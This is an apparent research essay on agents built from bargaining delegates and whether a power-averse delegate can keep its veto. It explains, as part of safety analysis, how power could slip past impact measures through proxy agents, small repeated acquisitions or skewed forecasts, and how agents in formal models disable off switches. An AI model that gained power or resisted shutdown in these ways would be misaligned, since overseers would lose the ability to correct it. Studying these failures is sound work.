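# Whether a power-averse delegate can keep its veto in an agent built on internal bargaining

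## Delegates, vetoes and the shared interest in power

Some proposed designs for artificial agents divide the agent into parts, each with its own goal, that choose an action by bargaining or voting. Each part is a *delegate*, though work on AI agents more often calls it a "subagent". A delegate may stand for a practical aim, such as curing disease, or for a moral view, such as utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing. In formal treatments, a delegate is a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, together with some say in the decision. It need not be a mind, and saying that it "wants" or "refuses" something is shorthand for which outcomes get higher numbers.

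In these designs, delegates that disagree about nearly everything else may still agree that the agent should have more power, because money, computing and control over institutions help with almost any goal. One remedy is to add a delegate whose utility falls as the agent's power rises, and to give it a veto. But other delegates that want a proposal to pass can bargain for that veto.

### The moral parliament

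The idea of internal delegates has a well-developed form in moral philosophy, where it was originally meant for people who must act while unsure which moral theory is true. In *Moral uncertainty*, a blog post about joint work with Toby Ord, Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining a parliament in which delegates represent each theory, in numbers proportional to the probability the person gives it. The delegates bargain for one another's support on various issues and then vote, and the person does what the parliament decides.

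Bostrom's illustration gives 10% probability to total utilitarianism and 90% to egoism. The parliament mostly does what egoism recommends, but the utilitarian delegates can give up their influence on most issues to get their way on the few they think matter most. The person might therefore donate part of their income to research on existential risks and otherwise live selfishly. Bostrom called the model "a kind of metaphor" and did not think it exactly correct. In a later comment, which the LessWrong discussion *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* reproduces, he added that the delegates should not engage in blackmail. He said he had not fully specified what this ruled out or defined who sets the agenda, and these gaps matter a good deal to anyone who wants to build such an agent.

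Newberry and Ord (2021) filled in some of the detail in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Before each vote, their delegates may trade votes on one motion for votes on another, introduce new options, or agree on a compromise. The voting rule gives even small minorities something to bargain with. In their example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives 40% credence to a view that counts only human welfare, 30% to one that also counts other vertebrates, 10% to one that counts all animals, and 20% to one that forbids pork outright. Newberry and Ord expect her parliament to settle on the curry, which no delegate strongly opposes, though it is not the first choice of the 70 delegates (out of 100) who represent the two largest views.

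Several writers on AI have since proposed building such a parliament. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) describes sub-agents that submit their decisions to an internal moral parliament, which draws on the ethical beliefs of several stakeholders. A component that is unsure of a judgement could ask humans for help, and the parliament might restrain a rogue agent faster than a person could. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) recommends the design as a guard against an AI that takes one moral view to an extreme, because it would probably make catastrophe less likely, though it guarantees nothing. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, also argue for a parliamentary approach to alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and suggest ways to develop and test it.

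### A share of the votes and a veto

In Newberry and Ord's parliament, a theory's power depends only on a person's credence in it. A theory gets no extra votes if it implies that every decision is a matter of life and death. Newberry and Ord count this as a main attraction because it prevents fanaticism, in which a theory that the person thinks very unlikely takes over her decisions because it implies enormous stakes. A delegation with 10% of the votes can push hard on a few issues by giving way on others, but it cannot guarantee a win on any of them.

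A *veto* is a delegate's right to block a proposal, whatever the other delegates think and however small its own share of the credence. The agent then takes the *default action* instead. In the example of Kira's dinner, each of the three dishes is impermissible on at least two of her four moral views. If every delegate could veto whatever its view held impermissible, the delegates would block all three dishes and Kira would get the default, presumably no dinner.

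If every delegate has a veto, the committee acts only by unanimous consent. Such a committee can have preferences that a single utility function cannot describe. Suppose one member cares about malaria research and another cares about flood maps. Whichever project the committee funds first, it keeps funding, because the member who cares about that project vetoes a switch to the other. The committee does not rank the two projects, but it does not cycle between them either. The essay *Why Not Subagents?* recalls an earlier argument that any system with gaps of this kind in its preferences can be viewed as such a committee, provided nobody can exploit the system. It then considers the reply that the members would contract with one another until the gaps closed.

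A unanimous committee's behavior depends heavily on its default, which is what happens when the members don't all agree. Any member can veto a change from the default, even if the default is itself a grab for power. A designer who wants the veto to make the agent cautious therefore has to choose a cautious default first.

A veto looks like the natural answer to the problem of "ensemble stability", which two workshops in Boston failed to solve, according to a participant in the Polymath discussion. The problem arises when an AI whose values come from several value systems that vote is designing a more powerful successor. Some of the value systems may propose a successor that represents only themselves, and a large enough coalition can outvote the rest and exclude them. The workshops found no voting system that reliably prevented this. The alternative was a special rule for building successors,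 but it needed a definition of "successor" without loopholes, which seemed very hard to write. With a veto, an excluded member could block the proposal, at least if the agent recognises the new system as something its members must approve and the member has not already given up its veto.

### Why delegates with different goals agree about power

More computing would let a delegate for medicine run more trials and a delegate for climate science run better models, so each has a reason to vote for it without sharing the other's goal. Philosophers use the term *instrumental convergence* for the idea that some things are useful for a very wide range of ends.

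*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives a version precise enough to check. An agent faces a finite tree of choices and chance events, and every path through the tree ends in some outcome. Each plan the agent could follow gives a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome. More power means a wider range of lotteries to choose from. If position A offers every lottery that position B offers, and others besides, then the best lottery in A is at least as good as the best in B whatever the agent's goal, and better for some goals.

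Under a stronger condition, A is strictly better than B for every agent that is not indifferent between all outcomes. The condition is that each lottery available in B lies in the interior of the set available in A, which means that from any of them the agent in A could shift a little probability in any direction. Starting from the lottery it would have picked in B, an agent that values one outcome above another can then move a little probability from the worse to the better. Any such agent would therefore also accept some small risk of a bad outcome to get to A. Tarsney offers money, energy and computing as likely examples, but cautions that a resource useful for literally any end is an idealisation.

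This result is about an agent that chooses alone, whereas delegates have to share power. The health research delegate gains nothing from a data centre that the climate delegate uses all the time. The reasoning still applies to two delegates. In A, they can take the lottery they would have agreed on in B and shift its probabilities slightly in any direction, and some shift will raise both utilities unless the two delegates rank all lotteries in exactly opposite orders. There are more exceptions with three or more delegates, because no shift helps everyone if some positively weighted sum of their utilities is the same in every outcome, as when they are dividing a fixed sum of money. Outside such cases, the extra power makes possible a *Pareto improvement*, a change that leaves at least one delegate better off and none worse off. Whether the delegates find it and stick to it depends on how they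 bargain.

Tarsney notes a limit to this result. Most real choices open some options and close others, and we often can't rank the two by power without knowing the agent's goals. Formal work in machine learning starts from different assumptions and supports a similar result. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) proved within a formal model that most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid deactivation, and extended the theorems to a wide range of suboptimal decision procedures.

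Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the next step in the usual argument, from "power would help with this goal" to "this agent will pursue power". Agents have several goals and do not sacrifice all the others to one. Thorstad could use more money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He mainly disputes a much stronger claim, that a wide range of agents would seek power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity. He argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish it.

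The argument about internal bargaining depends on a far weaker premise, that a proposal occasionally comes up which adds to the agent's power and which all the ordinary delegates like. Thorstad's objection is also weaker against a delegate than against a whole agent, because a health delegate has only one goal by construction. Any scruples the agent has must come from some other delegate, and if the designer left out fairness and the law, nothing in the bargaining weighs against the bank robbery. A moral parliament with a large delegation for a rule-based morality would handle this better than a committee of practical aims. On this reading, the objection is quite a good reason to add a power-averse delegate.

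Tarsney's argument does not cover a power-averse delegate that counts holding power as a loss in itself, however the agent uses it. Tarsney's agents care only about the final outcome, so they lose nothing by having an option they don't use.

### An agent that runs a charity's research

For example, an agent that runs a charity's research programme might have three delegates. Health wants progress on disease, Climate wants progress on climate science, and Restraint is the power-averse delegate. The agent can do one of three things.

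| Action | What the agent does | Health | Climate | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Carries on as before | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Modest | Rents computing for one project | 3 | 3 | -1 |
| Expand | Takes lasting control of a data centre | 8 | 8 | -6 |

The numbers are made up for illustration. Each delegate assigns zero to Wait, the default action. A participant in the Polymath discussion likewise assigned zero to a bill failing, since only the difference between passing and failing mattered. The delegates' scales have no common unit, so an 8 for Health and a -6 for Restraint do not mean that Health gains more than Restraint loses.

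Without Restraint, Health and Climate would agree on Expand, because Modest is a Pareto improvement on Wait for the two of them and Expand is one on Modest. If Restraint joins with an ordinary vote and no deals, it loses two to one. If it joins with a veto and uses it, the agent waits. Health and Climate then each miss out on 8 units, so they have a reason to look for something Restraint would accept.

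They might offer a *side payment*, which is anything a delegate gets for its consent that isn't part of the proposal. Suppose the charity already controls an older computer system, and Health and Climate promise to shut it down if Restraint consents to Modest. Say the shutdown is worth 2 to Restraint and −1 to each of the others. Modest with the promise is then worth 2 to Health, 2 to Climate and 1 to Restraint, and all three prefer that to waiting.

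*Vote trading* is the same sort of bargain, in which a delegate gives up its vote or veto on one matter in return for support on another. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* gives a political example: one group wants more immigration and cares little about tax, another wants low taxes and cares little about immigration, and the two trade votes. It also gives a moral example that is closer to Restraint's position. Utilitarian delegates would like to replace humanity with digital minds, and Kantian delegates, who hold to strict moral rules, adamantly oppose this. The two sides agree that humans will stay and that the AI will maximise their wellbeing. The Kantians keep what they care about most and concede something they hardly mind giving up. Restraint could do as well if it had votes to spare on questions unrelated to power. In the charity example it has only its veto, and power is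 the one subject on which the others want its consent.

The delegates can also *renegotiate*, replacing an earlier agreement or rule with one that all the parties now prefer. This includes the rule that gives Restraint its veto. Restraint might refuse to trade away its consent to Expand today, but agree next year to a new rule under which the agent no longer needs that consent.

Whether Restraint would agree to give up its veto depends on its utility function and on what the other delegates can offer. Whether rules could stop it depends on the bargaining procedure, and this matters only if Restraint would otherwise trade the veto away. Any rule that worked would also block deals like the one over the old computer system, which leave every delegate better off. The designer may want to block them anyway, because the people a veto is meant to protect are mostly outside the agent and take no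 part in the bargaining, and an offer good enough for Restraint may do nothing for them.

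## How power aversion is measured and when it has a price

In the charity example, Restraint gives Modest −1 and Expand −6. The *price* of an increase in the agent's power is the smallest compensation for which Restraint would consent to it. The two scores aren't enough to determine this price, because it depends on how Restraint's utility falls as the agent's power rises. Under some forms of aversion, even a very large increase has a price, while under others no compensation would be enough.

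### Three forms of aversion

Let p be the agent's power now and q its power if a proposal passes, both in some agreed unit. Let b be the value to Restraint of anything else the proposal brings. Waiting keeps power at p and b at zero. Restraint consents if the proposal is at least as good for it as waiting.

With a *linear penalty*, every extra unit of power costs Restraint the same amount, k:

U = b − k(q − p)

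Restraint gets zero from waiting, so it consents when b is at least k(q − p). This threshold is its price, which always exists, though it rises with the size of the proposal.

With a *penalty above a threshold* T, the agent can gain power at no cost to Restraint until it reaches T. If it starts at or below T, then:

U = b − k × max(q − T, 0)

The price is k × max(q − T, 0), which is zero for any proposal that stays within the threshold.

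An *absolute prohibition* on power above a limit L has *lexical priority* over Restraint's other goals, which means that no gain on those goals can make up for a breach. Restraint ranks every outcome with power above L lower than every outcome at or under L, and uses b only to compare outcomes on the same side of L. No b can win its consent to a proposal that breaks the limit, because Restraint would have to rank an outcome above L at least as high as waiting, which is under L. The prohibition therefore has no price, whereas a very large k only makes the price very high.

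Suppose the agent holds 10 units of power, Modest adds 1 and Expand adds 6. If k is 1, and the threshold and the limit are both 12, the prices are:

| Form of aversion | Price of Modest | Price of Expand |
|---|---|---|
| Linear penalty | 1 | 6 |
| Penalty above 12 | 0 | 4 |
| Prohibition above 12 | 0 | none exists |

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, draw a similar contrast between constraints and penalties for an agent that acts alone. An agent has to break eggs to make an omelette, and it can't put them back together. A constraint against making the starting state unreachable would rule out the omelette however large the reward, while a penalty would allow it if the reward were large enough. They prefer the penalty because it is more flexible, but in a bargain that flexibility means the delegate would give up its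 veto if offered enough in return.

The linear form needs a value for k, which is hard to choose. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, Naiff and Goel (2023) point out that an agent does nothing if its weight on impact is too high and may do harm if it is too low. A designer could start with a high weight and lower it until the agent becomes useful, but this assumes that some range of weights is both safe and useful and that people can tell when the agent has left it. For Restraint, k is the rate at which it exchanges power for other goods. If it values nothing except low power, b is always zero and k makes no difference to its choices. The other delegates can then win its agreement only by offering reductions in power.

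Uncertainty creates a different problem for a prohibition, because almost any action carries some chance of leaving the agent above the limit. If Restraint gives lexical priority to keeping that chance as low as possible, it will block a useful project that raises the chance by one in a billion. The designer can specify a tolerable chance instead, but then Restraint has no objection to any proposal just within it.

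A loss can also lack a price without any prohibition, if there is a ceiling on what the compensation can be worth. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, give an example in a measure of human power. They score each person's power in bits, so that someone who can reliably choose between two outcomes has 1 bit and someone who can choose among four has 2. They then combine the scores:

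P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

Here I is one person's power, the sum runs over everyone, and ξ sets how strongly the formula protects people who have little power. Suppose ξ = 2 and four people have 1 bit of power each. Each contributes ¼ to the sum, which comes to 1, so P is 0. If one of them loses all choice, that person alone contributes 1. The other three still contribute something however powerful they become, so P stays below 0 and no gain to them can make up for the loss. In a group of five who each start with 1 bit, a large enough gain to the other four could make up for it.

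Restraint could have a utility function with the same property. If everything the other delegates could ever give it were worth at most 5, they could not offer the 6 needed to compensate it for Expand in the linear case.

### Expand together with Decommission

Now suppose that Restraint has the linear form with k = 1 and cares only about the agent's total power. The agent has a further option, Decommission, in which it gives up 7 units of its existing holdings. If the effects of the two actions simply add up, the delegates' utilities are:

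| Action | Health | Climate | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand | 8 | 8 | −6 |
| Decommission | −2 | −2 | +7 |
| Expand plus Decommission | 6 | 6 | +1 |

All three delegates prefer the package to waiting, so Restraint consents to Expand. In return, it requires 6 units of reduced power, and the others give 7. Restraint could not have obtained Decommission by using its veto, because a veto only blocks proposals.

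The other forms of aversion don't necessarily block the package. It takes the agent from 10 units to 9, so a delegate with a threshold at 12 has no objection. A delegate that prohibits holdings above 12 has no objection either if the agent decommissions first, but if the agent expands first, it temporarily holds 16 units, which is over the limit. A prohibition on the act of taking lasting control of a data centre does block the package, whatever the agent gives up elsewhere. So a prohibition on total holdings may still allow Expand in exchange for less power elsewhere, even if no amount of other goods would be enough.

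Restraint gave up nothing by its own utility function when it made a deal with the other delegates, because it wanted less total power and got it. If total power is what makes the agent dangerous, the designer should be pleased as well.

But the old holdings might be servers that the charity's staff can switch off at any time, while the data centre would be hard for anyone to take back. In that case, if the designer was worried that people might lose the ability to correct the agent, the package is worse than waiting. Restraint's score is still +1, and nothing in the bargaining distinguishes the two cases. The fault would be in the measure, so a tougher negotiator with the same utility function would only have got a higher score on the wrong measure.

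The +1 also depends on an exchange rate between servers and data centres, which someone had to choose. Tarsney's initial definition of power probably can't be used to set this rate, because the package opens up options that need the data centre and closes ones that needed the old holdings. Tarsney also considers a looser definition, under which one position has more power than another if it includes the other's lotteries after the outcomes are relabelled. This definition ranks more pairs of positions, but it is a weaker guide to behavior, because an agent with randomly generated goals is at least as likely to choose the position with more power as the other one, but not necessarily more likely.

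### Attainable utility and relative reachability

Research on *impact measures*, formulas that score how far an action changes the world or the agent's ability to change it, offers some more careful candidates for Restraint's utility function. One is *attainable utility preservation*, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed as a way to limit the damage when designers give an agent the wrong goal. The designer picks a set of auxiliary goals, which can be quite unrelated to the agent's task. For each one, the agent estimates how much it could achieve from now on if it took a given action first, and how much if it did nothing for one step first. The penalty adds up the differences:

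Penalty(a) = Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|

Qᵢ is the best result the agent can expect on auxiliary goal i. The agent divides the penalty by the total it could achieve on these goals after doing nothing, multiplies it by a weight, and subtracts the result from the reward for its task. Turner and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds with randomly generated auxiliary goals, and as few as five were enough to make the agent avoid side effects that nobody had described to it.

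The vertical bars mean that gains count as well as losses. People don't usually mind if an agent becomes better able to do what they want, but counting gains can discourage it from preventing its own shutdown. An agent that is about to be switched off can achieve almost nothing afterwards, so disabling the off switch raises its score on nearly every goal. In one of the grid worlds, a variant that counted only losses disabled the switch, while the full version left it alone when it compared outcomes several steps ahead. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses the same penalty, including the absolute value, but replaces doing nothing with a baseline action.

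*Relative reachability*, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues proposed, penalizes an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. For every possible state, it compares how easily the agent could reach it from the present situation and from a baseline situation, then averages the reductions and counts increases as zero. They designed it to keep an agent from breaking things, and it works well for that in their tests. To measure power, it would have to count the increases instead. An agent that takes over a data centre can probably reach more states than before, but it receives no penalty for that increase.

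To compare the measures on the package, suppose there is a single scale of ability, on which Expand adds 6 and Decommission removes 7. A delegate whose utility is just the negative of the penalty then gets:

| Basis of Restraint's utility | Expand | Decommission | Both in one proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total power | −6 | +7 | +1 |
| Gains and losses, as in attainable utility preservation | −6 | −7 | −1 |
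| Losses only, as in relative reachability | 0 | −7 | −1 |

When attainable utility is Restraint's only concern, it refuses the package. If the agent decides on the two actions separately, or if they affect different auxiliary goals, the penalties don't cancel and the package scores −13. Nothing scores higher than waiting, which always scores zero, so offering Decommission can't compensate Restraint. With relative reachability, Restraint accepts Expand without compensation and objects to giving up the servers, which is roughly the opposite of what the designer wanted.

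With attainable utility preservation, Restraint therefore resists this deal, but it also resists Decommission. It would veto Decommission even though a designer might be glad to see the agent give up some power. More generally, Krakovna and colleagues mention that penalising every difference can get in the way of desirable changes more than penalising only losses does.

### The choice of baseline

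All these scores depend on the baseline that the designer compares the action with. Researchers have mostly considered three baselines, and each leads to a different kind of bad behavior.

An agent that compares the world with its *starting state* has a reason to resist changes that people make. In a grid world that Krakovna and colleagues built, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, and eating it is irreversible. Agents that used the starting state as their baseline took the dish off the belt with either of the two measures.

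The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted, so changes made by others no longer count against it. But this baseline can give the agent a reason to undo its own good work, which researchers call *offsetting*. In another grid world, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that would have broken it. Under most versions of the penalty, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because a broken vase was closer to the baseline.

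Expand plus Decommission is also a kind of offsetting, in which the agent makes up for a gain in one place with a loss in another. Offsetting is sometimes desirable. As Naiff and Goel observe, if a robot opens the door to go shopping, we want it to close the door again. But closing the door reverses the same change that the robot made, whereas scrapping old servers leaves the agent in control of the data centre.

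The *stepwise inaction baseline* compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized for each change only once, when it makes the change, so the penalty gives it no reason to undo the change later. But this baseline can underestimate effects that take time. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. If the only auxiliary goal is to stay on, and the agent discounts the future by 0.4% a step, the penalty for disabling the switch should be 250. But if the agent does nothing on the first step, it can still disable the switch on the second, so the one-step comparison gives a penalty of 1. Comparing outcomes further ahead, with the agent doing nothing after the first step in either case, gives the correct penalty in this example.

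Doing nothing is also a poor baseline when it is dangerous. A self-driving car that does nothing on a bend will crash, so an agent that compares its actions with the crash is not penalized for smaller damage, such as spilling coffee in the car. A veto with an incautious default has the same problem. If the default is to let an automatic purchase of computing go ahead, Restraint counts the purchase as no change.

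### Aversion to the agent's power or to anyone's

So far Restraint has cared only about power the agent itself acquires. A designer who thinks a takeover by a company or a government is no better than one by the agent might prefer a delegate that dislikes concentrated power in anyone's hands. But such a delegate can have a reason to favor Expand.

Suppose a company will take over the data centre if the agent doesn't, and would gain 9 units of power from it where the agent would gain 6. If Restraint counts only the agent's power, it scores Expand at −6, as before. If it counts anyone's power, it scores waiting at −9 and Expand at −6, so it prefers Expand by 3 units, and Health and Climate no longer have to offer it anything. A forecast that such a company will appear may be enough to produce this result, and Restraint may have no good way to check the forecast.

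This problem resembles the interference with the sushi. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) found that interference in an agent rewarded for keeping future tasks possible. Such an agent has a reason to stop others from doing irreversible things that would make those tasks harder. Their remedy is to count only the tasks that would have been possible under a default course of action. They prove that this removes the incentive to interfere in deterministic environments, where every action has a single certain result. The equivalent for Restraint would be to ignore any power that others would gain by default. That would remove its reason to pre-empt the company, but also the concern with other people's power that the designer wanted to add.

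*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) measures human power directly, by roughly counting the goals a person can achieve given what they know, how well they reason and what other people do. Heitzig and Potham derive this measure, which is in bits, from a set of axioms, and they criticise impact measures for taking the agent's perspective instead of measuring what humans can do. A Restraint built on human power seems closer to what the veto is for. It would object to Expand if Expand left the charity's staff with fewer options, and it would count the old servers only as far as people could use them.

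Giving an agent the goal of increasing human power does not make it averse to having power itself. In one of Heitzig and Potham's models, a person has a button that pauses the agent and another that destroys it. The agent helps the person reach their goals, so destroying it would permanently reduce human power as the agent measures it. Heitzig and Potham show that for most settings of the model, the agent disables the destroy button. It usually leaves the pause button working, unless it expects people to press one of the buttons too often or its help is too valuable. They also expect that such an agent could gain more power than the people it helps, for example by doing research that only it can understand. They consider it debatable whether this is a problem as long as humans gain too. A designer who thinks it is a problem would need to add a separate term for the agent's own power, and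 then decide how much human power the agent should give up to limit its own.

Tests of existing language models measure behavior rather than the amount of power. *SysAdmin* (2026), a benchmark from the company Propensity Labs, puts models in charge of a simulated Linux system and checks whether they acquire resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what the task requires. After correcting for errors in the automated grading, it reports a rate of such behavior between 0 and about 5%, depending on the model. Its definition would not suit Restraint well, because if Health's project really needs a data centre, Expand does not go beyond the task, yet the agent ends up just as powerful.

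### Power that escapes the measure

A measure based on the agent's own abilities can miss power held by other agents it creates. Attainable utility preservation penalizes changes in how well the agent itself could pursue the auxiliary goals. The agent could build a second agent to pursue Health's project and give up control of it. If the first agent's ability to pursue the auxiliary goals stays the same, there is no penalty, however much computing power the second agent acquires. In the charity example, the agent might set up an independent contractor that takes over the data centre. Restraint would score this at or near zero and consent without compensation.

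Naiff and Goel report that an agent can get around measures that stop it from increasing its abilities by building a second agent, but that this doesn't work against measures that stop it from reducing them. The first agent must not keep control of the second, or the second agent's abilities will count as the first's. The second agent must also accept some restrictions, or building it will incur a penalty, but these restrictions are loose. The first agent might instead persuade a person to act for it.

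One alternative is to score changes in the world regardless of who causes them. The review describes a proposal to track billions of facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange, and to penalise any differences from what they would otherwise have been. A contractor's data centre would then count as much as the agent's own. But power can grow a lot before anyone uses it, and an idle data centre might hardly change those facts.

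These scores also depend on a forecast of what the action will do. Naiff and Goel warn that an agent which judges impact by its own model of the world has an incentive to change the model. In a divided agent, the forecast could be skewed without any tampering by Restraint. If Health supplies the forecasts for computing projects, it can lower the penalty on Expand by underestimating how much control the data centre brings.

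Limits that apply to one decision at a time miss gradual growth. Suppose Restraint objects only to proposals that add more than 2 units of power. Modest adds 1, so it passes every month. After ten rentals the agent has gone from 10 units to 20, more than the 16 it would have had after Expand, and Restraint has never had a reason to use its veto. The stepwise baseline makes this easy to overlook because each rental becomes part of the baseline for the next. A linear penalty does count all ten units, but the other delegates can compensate Restraint for each one as it is added. A threshold of 12 on total holdings would catch the third rental, provided that the contractor's computers count towards the total.

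## Bargaining when the veto holder prefers inaction

Restraint gives waiting a score of zero and any increase in the agent's power a negative score, so it does best by using its veto every time unless another delegate offers it something. Wentworth and Lorell ran into the same problem in 2024 with a design for an agent that people can switch off.

### Two delegates and an off switch

An agent with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off. If its designers reward it for shutting down, it may press the switch itself. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tried to specify an agent that obeys a shutdown button, doesn't try to influence whether anyone presses it, and builds the same two traits into any new agents it creates. They had trouble meeting all these requirements at once.

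Wentworth and Lorell divide the agent into two delegates. The task delegate pursues whatever goal the designers set, and the shutdown delegate wants the agent to shut down. The agent takes a first action, sees whether people press the shutdown button, and then takes a second action. The delegates must agree on each action, or the agent takes a default action instead.

The task delegate plans as though nobody will press the button, and the shutdown delegate plans as though somebody certainly will. Each fixes the button's state in its causal model of the world and cuts the links from everything that would normally affect it, an operation written do(). Nothing the agent does can change the button in the edited model, so neither delegate sees any point in trying. They also readily agree to make control of the second action depend on the button, because each expects to get that control.

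The vetoes matter most for the first action, which must be at least as good as the default for both delegates. Suppose the task delegate proposes building a second agent that pursues the task and ignores the button. The shutdown delegate expects the button to be pressed and the second agent to keep working afterward. If it prefers the default to that outcome, it vetoes the proposal.

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their design assumes someone can write both utility functions, and that the delegates will negotiate instead of hacking their way to control of the agent. They also acknowledge that the design gives the agent no reason to keep the button working, or to avoid actions that happen to kill the people who might press it.

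The proposal for letting people press the button at any time is to add one delegate for each moment at which the first press could come, and one for the case where it never comes. Each new delegate would also have a veto. If a hundred delegates each blocked 1% of proposals independently, about 63% of proposals would fail. The real figure would probably be much lower, because delegates for neighbouring moments want nearly the same things and would mostly block the same proposals. The problem would be worse for an agent with a separate delegate for every instruction that people might give it.

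### When the default is the best outcome

Doing nothing is the obvious cautious default, but the shutdown delegate will veto every agreement if none could suit it better than doing nothing. Wentworth and Lorell consider this the more important of the two new problems their design creates. In their arguments they simply assume that the default isn't the best outcome for either delegate.

Restraint has the same problem if it cares only about power and the charity's agent has no holdings to give up, because no outcome then scores above zero. Lotteries don't help, since an average of such scores can't be above zero either. Health and Climate can't win Restraint's agreement by offering concessions on other subjects, so the agent won't rent any computers.

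If waiting is Restraint's best outcome, the others have nothing to offer it and the agent never acts. If some outcome scores above zero, they can use it to win Restraint's consent. Restraint accepted Modest because of the charity's older computer system, and Expand because of Decommission. The designer presumably wants a delegate that accepts Modest and refuses Expand, but with a linear penalty, whatever wins consent to Modest can, in larger amounts, win consent to Expand.

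A reader of the shutdown proposal suggested keeping "do nothing" as the default and adding a second option, in which the agent does nothing and the shutdown delegate also gets one point of reward. The default is then no longer that delegate's best outcome. Applied to Restraint, this approach lets other delegates offer it reward points for its consent. If Health and Climate can attach 2 points to Modest, Restraint scores it at +1 and consents, but attaching 7 points to Expand would have the same effect. A cap of 5 points per decision would allow Modest and block Expand. It would also allow any number of Modests, one after another, each with its own 2 points.

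A penalty that applies only above a threshold partly resolves the dilemma. If the threshold is 12 units, Wait and Modest both score zero, the highest possible score, so Restraint has no reason to block Modest. Expand scores −4, and nobody can make up for that by offering Restraint an outcome that scores above zero. The dilemma depended on Restraint preferring waiting to everything else, but here it likes many outcomes equally. The designer still has to decide how an indifferent delegate votes. If Restraint blocks whatever doesn't improve on the default, the agent is stuck again. If it consents, the agent can grow up to the threshold, so the designer must have put the threshold in the right place.

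A veto might also block investments, which involve a loss now for a later benefit. The shutdown delegate is sure that the button will be pressed, so it expects never to see that benefit. Wentworth replied that a loss for the task need not be a loss for the shutdown delegate, since the two have different utility functions. Similarly, Restraint objects to Modest because of the computing, but it would not object to a project that cost Health money for ten years without adding to the agent's power.

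### Choosing among agreements

When the default leaves room for agreement, there may be several agreements that every delegate prefers to it. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) uses bargaining theory to choose among such agreements, with moral theories as the bargainers. Bargaining theory starts from the *disagreement point*, the utilities that the delegates get if bargaining fails. With a veto, these are the utilities of the default action. No delegate will accept less than it would get at the disagreement point, and a delegate with little to gain from agreement is in a stronger bargaining position.

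The *Nash bargaining solution* is the outcome that maximises the product of the delegates' gains over the disagreement point. If u is a delegate's utility from an outcome and d its utility at the disagreement point, the solution for the charity maximises:

(u − d for Health) × (u − d for Climate) × (u − d for Restraint)

*Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn't solve the Shutdown Problem* (A.H., 2024) lists the four conditions that lead to this formula. The solution must leave no possible Pareto improvement. It must not depend on the units or zero point of anyone's utility. It must stay the same if an option the delegates would have rejected is removed, and it must not depend on the order in which the delegates are listed.

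To see the formula at work, suppose that all three delegates have a veto and that the charity's default is no longer to wait. A contract with a computing supplier renews itself unless the delegates agree on something else. The renewal is worth 1 each to Health and Climate. It costs Restraint 4 in one version of the contract and 7 in a larger version, so the disagreement points are (1, 1, −4) and (1, 1, −7). The gains, in the order Health, Climate, Restraint, are:

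| Action | Gains over (1, 1, −4) | Product | Gains over (1, 1, −7) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | −1, −1, 4 | vetoed | −1, −1, 7 | vetoed |
| Modest | 2, 2, 3 | 12 | 2, 2, 6 | 24 |
| Expand | 7, 7, −2 | vetoed | 7, 7, 1 | 49 |

With the smaller contract the solution is Modest, because it is the only action that nobody vetoes. With the larger one it is Expand, by 49 to 24. Restraint has the same utility function and the same veto in both cases, and it consents to the data centre in the second because the default would be even worse. Its favourite action, Wait, now needs the consent of Health and Climate, who would lose by it. (An agent that uses the formula has to remove vetoed actions before it multiplies. The two losses in the first row would otherwise cancel and give Wait a product of 4 or 7.)

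A steeper penalty makes no difference if Restraint cares only about power, because doubling the penalty doubles every product, so the same option still wins. Changing the default has far more effect.

### Lotteries and bargaining weights

Bargaining theory usually lets the parties agree on a lottery. In the case of the smaller contract, let x be the chance that the agent takes Expand, with Modest otherwise. Health and Climate each expect to gain 2 + 5x, and Restraint expects to gain 3 − 5x, so the product is:

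(2 + 5x)² × (3 − 5x)

This is highest at x = 4/15, where it is about 18.5, compared with 12 for Modest alone. Restraint would veto Expand if it were certain, but accepts a 27% chance of Expand because the lottery gives Restraint an expected utility of about −2.3, which is better than the default's −4. With the larger contract, lotteries help Restraint by lowering the chance of Expand from 1 to 2/3.

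A designer may not want an agent that settles such questions by chance. A gamble on lasting control of a data centre isn't a compromise between having it and not having it, and the charity's staff can't average the result over many draws. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss a similar problem for James, a donor torn between a charity for the poor and one for animals. If each moral theory values every extra pound equally, splitting his money can be optimal under the Nash solution, but so is tossing a suitably weighted coin and giving everything to the winner. They doubt that people who like splitting their donations would accept the coin toss.

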